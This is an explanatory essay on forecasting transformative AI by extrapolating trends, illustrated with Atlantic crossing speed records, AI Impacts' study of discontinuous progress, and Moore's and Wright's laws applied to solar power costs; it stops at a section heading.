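# Forecasting transformative AI by extrapolating from the current state of the art

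## What it means to extrapolate from the state of the art

To forecast a technology by extrapolating from the state of the art, a forecaster measures the best performance that any existing system has reached, works out how fast that performance has been rising, and extends the trend to estimate when the event of interest will happen. In artificial intelligence, the event is usually some version of human-level or "transformative" AI. The trend may be in test scores, the computing power that goes into a model, or the length of the tasks a model can finish.

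Until recently, forecasters had few AI trends to extrapolate. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) looked for trends that could date transformative AI and found almost none. The best candidate was a projection of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. There are now many such trends, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how groups such as Epoch AI and METR systematically track and extend them.

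Karnofsky's essay also supplied the usual definition of the goal. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added three descriptions, any one of which would do:

- AI that could carry out, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
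- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a change by itself.

A system could qualify as transformative AI without consciousness or many human abilities, so the term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some writers have since used the term for a change on the scale of electricity, and others for one on the scale of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Two forecasters who agree on every data point can still differ by decades if they use different definitions.

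### A journey on foot

A forecaster who extrapolates from the state of the art chooses a measure to plot, a curve to draw through it, a driver to count on for further progress, and a threshold that marks arrival. For example, suppose a traveller must walk 3,000 km and has been managing 30 km a day. The measure is distance, the curve is a straight line, the driver is the traveller's legs, and the threshold is 3,000 km, so the forecast is 100 days.

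Suppose a car becomes available at the end of day 20, and it covers 600 km a day. The traveller has walked 600 km by then, so the remaining 2,400 km take four days. The traveller arrives on day 24, 76 days earlier than forecast. The forecast was wrong because it assumed the traveller would walk the whole way. Measuring the walking pace more carefully would not have helped, since it really was 30 km a day.

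If a sea crosses the road at kilometre 2,000, the forecast errs in the opposite direction. The walker is on schedule every evening until day 67, then reaches the shore and stops. The car would not help either, because it can only reach the same shore sooner, on day 23. The journey needs a boat, and no amount of data about walking or driving shows when someone will build one.

A forecast can therefore be too late because a new method appears, or too early because a needed method is missing. But some trends already include changes of method. Suppose the forecaster has a century of record times for the route, first on foot, then on horseback, then by rail. Extending that trend assumes that new vehicles will keep coming at about the old rate, so a separate allowance for the invention of the car would count the same thing twice. A line through the best of successive technologies is called an envelope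 curve. Speeds across the Atlantic, as ships gave way to aircraft, form one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has generalized this idea into a theory, which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes as a "cascade of S-curves": each technology grows fast and levels off, but the next one takes over at a steeper pace, and together they produce steady exponential growth.

The first reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique behind them, which lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Whether these models broke with the existing trend or continued it depends on where the trend starts. A trend from 2010 onwards already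 includes the move to the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, so another new idea is roughly what one would expect from it. One couldn't infer this from a trend fitted to two or three years of a single technique, because it would include no earlier change of technique.

### Choosing the measure

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky explains why AI ability is hard to measure. Forecasting would be easier if AI systems passed a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam some time later, and so on at a regular pace up to Nobel-worthy research. But AI systems have developed abilities in a different order from children. Computers played chess better than any human long before they could reliably tell a picture of a dog from one of a cat. Karnofsky also reports seeing one AI researcher call a new result huge while another called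 it minor, and he doubts that anyone could define a scale of "impressiveness" that experts would accept.

Forecasters plot quantities they can measure, such as benchmark scores and training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Benchmark scores are close to what people care about, but they cannot exceed 100%, and Sarma and colleagues note that test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It has no fixed upper limit, but it is an input, so it measures the size of the effort better than the resulting ability.

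METR, which tests AI systems, uses a third measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Hours are easier to interpret than a test score, but equal steps on the scale are not necessarily equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

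Benchmark performance can also differ from performance in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A benchmark can still track progress despite a gap this large, but the date when AI can do week-long tasks on the benchmark would differ from the date when it can do them at work.

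In an older example from the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction and applied it to technology in general, then to thought itself, neither of which it measured. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams concluded the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Drawing the curve

Three curves do most of the work. In each, *y* is the measure, *t* is time and *y₀* is the value at the start.

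- **Linear:** *y* = *y₀* + *rt*. The measure gains the same amount *r* in every unit of time, like the walker's kilometres.
- **Exponential:** *y* = *y₀* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The measure doubles in every period *T*, the doubling time.
- **Sigmoid:** *y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))). The measure grows almost exponentially at first, at a rate *k*, rises fastest at the midpoint *m*, and then levels off towards a ceiling *L*.

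The same measurements can support very different dates, depending on the curve fitted to them. Suppose a measure stood at 1 seven months ago, stands at 2 today, and has to reach 1,000. A straight line adds 1 every seven months and reaches 1,000 in about 580 years. An exponential needs nine more doublings, which take a little over five years, while a sigmoid with a ceiling of 800 never reaches 1,000.

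If a quantity grows exponentially, the time it takes to reach a threshold is *T* × log₂(threshold ÷ *y₀*), where *T* is the doubling time and *y₀* is the current value. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is 70 months if the doubling time is seven months, and 35 months if it is half that. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage. An error in the threshold has less effect because the formula takes its logarithm. Someone who sets the threshold ten times too low underestimates the wait by only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the seven-month doubling time.

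The seven-month figure is the approximate doubling time of METR's time horizon from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues add that more recent data suggest the trend may be speeding up. The estimate also depends on which part of the data is used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a doubling time of 196 days for all of its original data and 165 days for the part from 2023 on. At those rates, ten doublings take 5.4 and 4.5 years, respectively.

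A worse problem with sigmoids is that early data reveal little about the ceiling. A sigmoid at level *y* with ceiling *L* grows at the proportional rate *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), so a tenth of the way to its ceiling it is still growing at 90% of its original rate. With noisy measurements, nobody could tell it from an exponential. Even forecasters who are sure that growth must level off can misjudge the ceiling. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted a sigmoid to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but the fitted ceiling was 20 points too low even in a case that favoured a sigmoid, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. AI ability has no such known maximum.

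### What keeps the trend going, and where it ends

A trend continues only while something drives it. One main driver of AI progress is training compute, which has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for the leading models since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At fivefold a year, five more years would multiply it by about 3,000, and someone would have to supply the money, chips and electricity. The other main driver is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less compute. The two effects multiply, so if a developer uses five times the compute and better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result, the effect is like a tenfold increase in compute under the old methods.

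Steady progress can depend on ever-increasing effort. Fisher and Severini cite economic research finding that the productivity of research, across many fields, halves about every 13 years. Where that holds, progress slows once research effort stops growing. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because data or energy run short, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Extrapolating means assuming by default that progress will continue at its present rate. That is a reasonable starting point, but forecasters should have some reason beyond a good fit to past data to believe that whatever has sustained the trend will last until the date in question.

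The last choice is the threshold. Karnofsky compares the task to watching a pot of water heat up. An observer who knows that the water has warmed from 70°F to 150°F and will boil at 212°F can forecast boiling before any bubbles appear.

The analogy makes forecasting AI look easier than it is. People know the boiling point of water because they have boiled it before, but nobody has yet seen a measure of AI reach the level at which AI becomes transformative.

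The threshold also depends on which event the forecaster has in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it has a measurable effect on society. After electricity came to American factories, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads much faster, so the lag for AI may be far shorter, but a forecast of when a capability will first exist is still different from a forecast of when it will measurably affect society.

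### Other ways to get a date

The obvious alternative is to ask experts, who can consider things that no chart contains, such as a promising idea that has not yet produced results. But their answers are fragile. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers need time to adopt what machines can do, which would explain some gap, but probably not one of 69 years. Karnofsky suspected in 2016 that most people answer such surveys off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts.

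Another approach is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, or how much it would take to train something comparable, and then project when that much will be affordable. This supplies a threshold that benchmark trends lack, but the threshold is shaky because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and nobody has shown that matching it is enough to produce comparable intelligence.

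The approaches overlap. A brain-based forecast takes its threshold from biology, then extends the trend in computing costs to get a date. An expert who answers a survey may well be extending a trend in how impressive recent systems seem to them, without stating the measure, the curve or the threshold.

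## Atlantic crossing speeds when ships gave way to aircraft

The traveller's switch from walking to driving has a real counterpart in the North Atlantic crossing. People have made the journey for centuries, shipping lines competed for the speed record from the 1840s, and the record passed from ships to aircraft in 1919. Most of the figures below come from record speeds collected by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, or 1.15 mph. The last column shows how long it would take to travel 3,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from New York to London, at each speed.

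| Year | Vehicle | Average speed (knots) | Time for 3,000 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Sailing ship (Columbus's second voyage) | 5.8 | 22 days |
| 1838 | *Sirius*, paddle steamer | 8.0 | 16 days |
| 1884 | *Oregon*, steamship | 18.6 | 6.7 days |
| 1909 | *Mauretania*, steamship | 26.1 | 4.8 days |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy, propeller bomber | 106 | 28 hours |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, propeller airliner | 174 | 17 hours |
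| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, propeller airliner | 288 | 10 hours |
| 1973 | Concorde, supersonic airliner | 1,035 | 2.9 hours |
| 1974 | SR-71, spy plane | 1,569 | 1.9 hours |
| 2020 | Boeing 747, ordinary jet airliner | about 610 | 4.9 hours |

AirlineRatings' *British Airways 747 sets New York-London subsonic record* describes a flight that took 4 hours 56 minutes, helped by storm winds. The flight set the subsonic record but not the overall one.

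A change of vehicle does not always produce a jump in speed. In 1830 a fast sailing ship, the *Columbia*, crossed the Atlantic in just under 16 days, so the first regular steamers were no faster than the best sailing ships, but they were more reliable and had more room to improve.

### A forecast from 1910

Suppose a forecaster in 1910 wanted to predict how fast people would cross the Atlantic. The *Sirius* had averaged 8.03 knots in 1838 and the *Mauretania* 26.06 knots in 1909, a gain of about a quarter of a knot a year. Extending that linear trend gives 28.6 knots for 1919. An exponential through the same two points doubles every 42 years and gives 30.8 knots for 1919.

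In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. The linear trend in ship speeds would have reached that speed in 2224, and the exponential trend would have reached it in 1994.

AI Impacts calls a jump like this a discontinuity and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. At the rate of the straight line above, the progress made by the flight would have taken 315 years. It took ten, so the discontinuity is 305 years. AI Impacts uses many more records and calculates 351 years.

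The forecast was also wrong about ships, but for them it was too high. No liner beat the *Mauretania* until 1929, when the *Bremen* averaged 27.8 knots. The straight line gives 31 knots for that year and the exponential gives 36. The commercial incentive to build faster ships was already weakening when the forecast was made. Fast liners burned a lot of coal and shook badly, and the White Star Line had decided that its passengers preferred comfort to saving a day. Cunard built the *Mauretania* and its sister ship only with a government loan of £2.5 million and an annual subsidy.

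A forecaster in 1910 might have done better by looking at aircraft, which were already faster than ships. Louis Blériot had flown at 48 mph (42 knots) in August 1909, and by September 1913 the record was 127 mph, faster than Alcock and Brown's average six years later. But aircraft lacked range. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that a plane had to fly about 1,600 miles in one hop before its speed counted towards the Atlantic record. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the *Mauretania*'s average. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ship trend in 1903. Instead, sixteen years of steady improvement in aircraft speed showed up in the Atlantic record all at once in 1919.

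In 1910, the useful trend to plot was the distance aircraft could fly. Grace thinks an observer could have foreseen a later jump in the same way. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must first reach at least about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft in the 1950s. Anyone following rocket speeds could have worked out that the first missile with enough range would break the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean by a huge margin. The Soviet R-7 did so in August 1957, at about 10,000 knots. The right trend is easier to spot in hindsight, because a forecaster has to pick it out from many minor trends that will never matter.

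The switch from ships to aircraft was less abrupt for trips around the world than for Atlantic crossings, probably because range mattered less. A pilot can circle the world in short hops, but the Atlantic has few places to land. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere found that the switch in the fastest trips around the world, in 1931, equalled either 11 or about 40 years of earlier progress, depending on whether one plots the time taken or its logarithm.

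### The Air Force speed chart of 1953

A forecaster can draw an envelope curve through the fastest vehicles of any type instead of extending the trend for ships. The basic argument for trusting such a curve, given by Ayres (2006) in *Turning Point*, is that the economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not.

The best-known example is a chart of the history of speed that staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew in 1953. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, publicised it in a 1961 essay, now online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (2011). His version runs from a walker at 4 mph in 30,000 BC through horses, ships, trains and aircraft to rockets. The speed of each type of vehicle rose steeply and then levelled off, but a faster type always took over, so the overall curve kept getting steeper.

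According to Stine, Air Force officers used the chart to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth altogether, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Air Force Magazine (2007) reprints the Soviet announcement, which gives the satellite's speed as about 8,000 metres per second. A Soviet probe passed escape velocity in January 1959.

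Experts did much worse, even after Sputnik. An introduction to Stine's essay lists some of their forecasts. I. M. Levitt, who directed a planetarium, expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion at the start of 1958 and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. The experts needed about two years of actual space flight to catch up. By January 1960, *Look* had new estimates from well-informed sources, which correctly put people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

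Several problems limit how much the chart's success shows. Stine's account is second-hand and dates from after Sputnik, although he worked closely with a former head of the office that drew the chart. People are also more likely to retell forecasts that came true than forecasts that failed. Some of the data are poor. Stine has ships reaching 40 mph in 1800, but the *Mauretania* reached only 30 mph a century later.

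The claim about the Moon is weaker still. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes the writer Damien Broderick as saying that the Air Force could go to the Moon "quite soon after that", if it chose to pay for the research. This forecast is conditional and gives no date. The Technium adds that none of the necessary technology existed in 1953, which overstates the case. German V-2 rockets had reached an altitude of 175 km in 1944, so the people who made the chart could see which vehicle came next.

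Stine then carried the curve much further. He noticed that it bent upwards even on graph paper that turns an exponential into a straight line. Growth of this kind is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest example is a hyperbola:

speed = *C* / (*t₀* − *t*)

Here *C* is a constant and *t₀* is the date at which speed becomes infinite. Speed doubles each time the remaining wait halves. Stine put *t₀* at 1982 and wrote that crewed vehicles would by then achieve "near-infinite speeds". Crewed spacecraft orbit at about 17,500 mph. A hyperbola that passes through that speed in 1961 reaches 35,000 mph in mid-1971, 70,000 mph in late 1976, and the speed of light about five hours before *t₀*. Stine's curve was steeper. In 1982 the fastest anyone had travelled was still about 25,000 mph, on the Apollo missions to the Moon.

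In *STINE*, a mailing-list post with an extract from a book, Broderick (1997) points out that nothing material can go faster than light and that even getting close takes enormous energy. Stine answered the energy problem with another extrapolation, calculating that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. When Broderick (1996) asked him about these forecasts decades later, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

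Broderick also dismisses the speed curve for "linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". That can't be the whole problem, because every envelope curve links different technologies, including the one that gave the right date for Sputnik. Engineers had to improve a kind of rocket that already flew to reach orbit by 1957, whereas reaching near-infinite speed by 1982 would have meant inventing a vehicle that Stine admitted he could not describe and that would have had to break a known law of physics.

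### Why airspeed records stopped rising

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The record speed rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955. In March 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it from 822 to 1,132 mph, which was 19 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965, and later levelled off.

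A forecaster who extended the new rate from the 1965 record of 2,070 mph would have expected about 3,500 mph by 1976 and 9,900 mph by 2026. The SR-71 set a record of 2,193 mph in July 1976, and no aircraft of its kind has beaten it since.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, each of which hit its limits and gave way to another. The last type of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, close to the SR-71's record, and there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, showed that faster flight was physically possible when it reached 7,273 km/h (4,519 mph) in 1967. But rockets were expensive to fly, and few customers needed that much speed within the atmosphere.

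Airline passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could on Concorde. A Concorde once flew from New York to London in under 2 hours 53 minutes, two hours less than the record-breaking 747, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that only British Airways and Air France ever operated it, and they retired it in 2003. Airlines competed on price instead. AI Impacts found signs that hardly anyone was still trying to break the Atlantic record. In 1979 a crew set a new subsonic record in an aircraft from 1965, apparently without much planning.

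An engineer who knew the engines and an economist who knew the market might have predicted all this in 1965. The speed records alone showed no sign of it, since they were rising faster than ever.

### How often trends jump

The Atlantic crossing alone cannot show how often a new method upsets a forecast. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, examined 38 technological trends in 21 areas. It extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential and recorded every point that arrived at least ten years earlier than predicted. It found 88 such jumps, 39 of which were at least a century ahead of the trend. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more.

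Many of those jumps are doubtful because the earlier trend was short or irregular. The largest in the Atlantic data, at 1,465 years, is Columbus's second voyage, but the earlier data come mostly from his first. The researchers therefore judged which jumps clearly broke with a well-established trend. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
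|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
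| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a passenger across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Grace explains that over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong. Nuclear fission was a new source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the US government spent the equivalent of $23 billion on the bomb. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a slightly weaker version could not be built first. In an online discussion of *observed patterns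 around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people overstate the role of the physics and overlook the effort of producing enough uranium and plutonium. Another calls this an attempt to explain away a real break in the trend.

Whether even this counts as a jump depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

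The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used to extrapolate the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was 400 years early on a straight line or an exponential. But the size of British warships had been growing along something like a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, but shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years. How early the R-7 rocket was also depends on the baseline. It was 500 years ahead of the trend for ships and aircraft, but it launched Sputnik on the date that Stine says the Air Force had read off its envelope curve.

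On average, each trend in these counts had a clear jump of at least a century about once in a thousand years. That gives a 30-year forecast about a 3% chance of running into one. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Speed across the Atlantic is an especially jumpy example, since four of the ten events involve it. But the average includes long stretches of early history with little progress and poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. For a fast-moving technology that attracts heavy investment, 3% could be too low.

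Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore reconsider the trend's slope as well as its starting point, although Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

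Two of the trends were in AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its previous trend. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, so even a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won a major contest in 2012 and led many researchers to adopt its methods. It was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was based on just two years of contest results.

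## Cost trends in solar panels, chips and other technologies

Speed records show how badly extrapolation can fail. Cost data are a better guide to how well it usually works, because researchers have yearly figures for dozens of products and can check thousands of forecasts instead of a few famous ones. Most of their tests compare two rules for forecasting costs.

Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters have since generalized it, and some have used it to estimate when computers would match the human brain. In the general form, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year:

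*y* = *B*e^(−*μt*)

Here *y* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, *t* is time in years, *B* is the initial cost and *μ* is the rate of decline.

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft costs by Theodore Wright. It links cost to *x*, the total number of units ever produced:

*y* = *Bx*^(−*w*)

In this version, *B* is the cost of the first unit, and unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only how a fixed design becomes cheaper to build as workers gain experience and get better tools, not improvements in the design itself.

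Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast if production grows exponentially. Sahal showed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g* and costs fall at a constant rate *μ*, the exponent in Wright's law is *w* = *μ*/*g*. For example, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year while production doubled about every three years, so costs fell by about 26% with each doubling. Either law fits that history. Their forecasts differ if production growth speeds up or slows down, because only Wright's law makes costs depend on production.

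### Testing the rules on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found exponential improvement outside information technology, even in beer, though at a slower rate. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, covering between 10 and 39 years each, and used them to test forecasting rules by hindcasting. This means fitting a rule to the data available by some past year, then comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened.

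Repeating this for every possible year and five rules gave 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A sixth rule, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error starts between 0.16 and 0.19 and grows by about 0.025 with each additional year of forecast horizon. This means a typical five-year forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and a typical 20-year forecast by a factor of nearly 3. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

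These tests gave Wright's law an advantage because they used the true production figures for future years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) did the same for 51 products and still found the two laws about equally accurate. Production had grown so smoothly that the production figures added little information beyond the date.

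Forecasters who only need the cost in a given year can use Moore's law. Wright's law is more useful for predicting how costs would change if a government paid for extra production, but only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues note that lower costs can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Other researchers have found technologies that improved a lot with hardly any production.

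### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln *y*ₜ = ln *y*ₜ₋₁ − *μ* + *n*ₜ

Each year the log cost falls by *μ* and moves up or down by a random shock *n*, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of *K*. Shocks have lasting effects. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from that higher cost.

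The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate *μ*, then extends that rate *τ* years into the future from the latest cost. The expected squared error in log cost is:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which add up over the years. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated slope, which affects every year of the forecast. A longer record reduces only the slope error, which is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the record.

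Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated *μ* at 0.10 and *K* at 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for five years later is 0.82 × e^(−0.5), or $0.50. The expected squared error is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/33) = 0.13, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36. Moving two standard deviations either way multiplies or divides the forecast by about 2, giving a range of $0.24 to $1.02.

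Over 20 years, the central forecast is $0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.85. Two standard deviations are a factor of 5.5 in either direction, so the range is $0.02 to $0.61. The table shows how these ranges would change with a shorter or longer record.

| Yearly changes on record | Range after 5 years | Range after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.19 to $1.28 | $0.006 to $2.23 |
| 33 | $0.24 to $1.02 | $0.02 to $0.61 |
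| Unlimited | $0.25 to $0.97 | $0.03 to $0.42 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies, each made from six years of earlier data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because years when costs fall unusually fast or slowly tend to be followed by similar years. Correcting for this widens the 20-year range for solar panels to between $0.01 and $1.12.

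The hindcasts also included some sharp changes of trend, like those in the Atlantic speed records, but these were too small and too rare to make the forecasts useless. The researchers found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast over longer periods, for which the researchers had less data.

### Official forecasts for solar power

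A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013, the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Even so, the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that shows these projections from successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*.

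Cost projections were too cautious as well. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs would have fallen by 23% over the decade, but they fell by 80%. The IEA's projections of the cost of solar electricity were also consistently too high, even in its most optimistic scenarios. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law came much closer.

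The modellers present their projections as scenarios, not forecasts, but governments use them to plan. Way and colleagues trace part of the error to limits that modellers built in, such as a minimum cost for solar power. Way's team knows of no evidence for these minimums, and actual costs have repeatedly dropped below them. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, recent studies still find many projections for solar power and batteries too pessimistic.

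Solar power costs have fallen faster than the long-run trend. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that installation costs fell 88% between 2010 and 2025, whereas the 10% annual trend in panel prices would have given a fall of 78%. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than predicted by experts, Moore's law or Wright's law. The laws did better than the experts, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

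Extrapolating the amount of solar power has worked less well than extrapolating its cost. A 2014 IEA scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond instead extended the 42.5% annual growth in solar energy, which gave 20% of all the world's energy by 2027. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* gives median estimates of 12.3% of electricity in 2030 and 19.6% in 2040, so solar power would pass 16% in about 2035, 15 years earlier than in the IEA scenario. But the 12.3% of electricity estimated for 2030 is only about 5% of all energy, so Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation was much too high. They had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

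Growth in solar installations has stopped, at least for a while. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, though it forecast 649 as recently as August. Both attribute the fall to China, which accounted for over 60% of new capacity in 2025. Changes to the Chinese power system that year forced solar producers to sell their electricity on the open market at much lower prices.

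The IEA expects installations to recover to only 632 gigawatts by 2030. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the agency's total for 2026 to 2031, which averages 600 gigawatts a year. The agency is again forecasting a plateau, but this time it can point to a fall that has already begun and a specific reason for it, which nobody could have found in the installation figures.

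The slowdown may also show which of the two laws predicts costs better. According to IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), the world had 2,960 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including about 690 added that year (the IEA counted 634). Capacity grew by about 30% in 2025, but adding 547 gigawatts in 2026 would increase it by only about 18%. Under Moore's law, the cost should still fall by about 10% in 2026. Under Wright's law, with costs falling 26% each time capacity doubles, it should fall by about 7%. Costs are too noisy for one year to show which law is more accurate, though several years of slow growth might.

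### Why trends can outlast individual inventions

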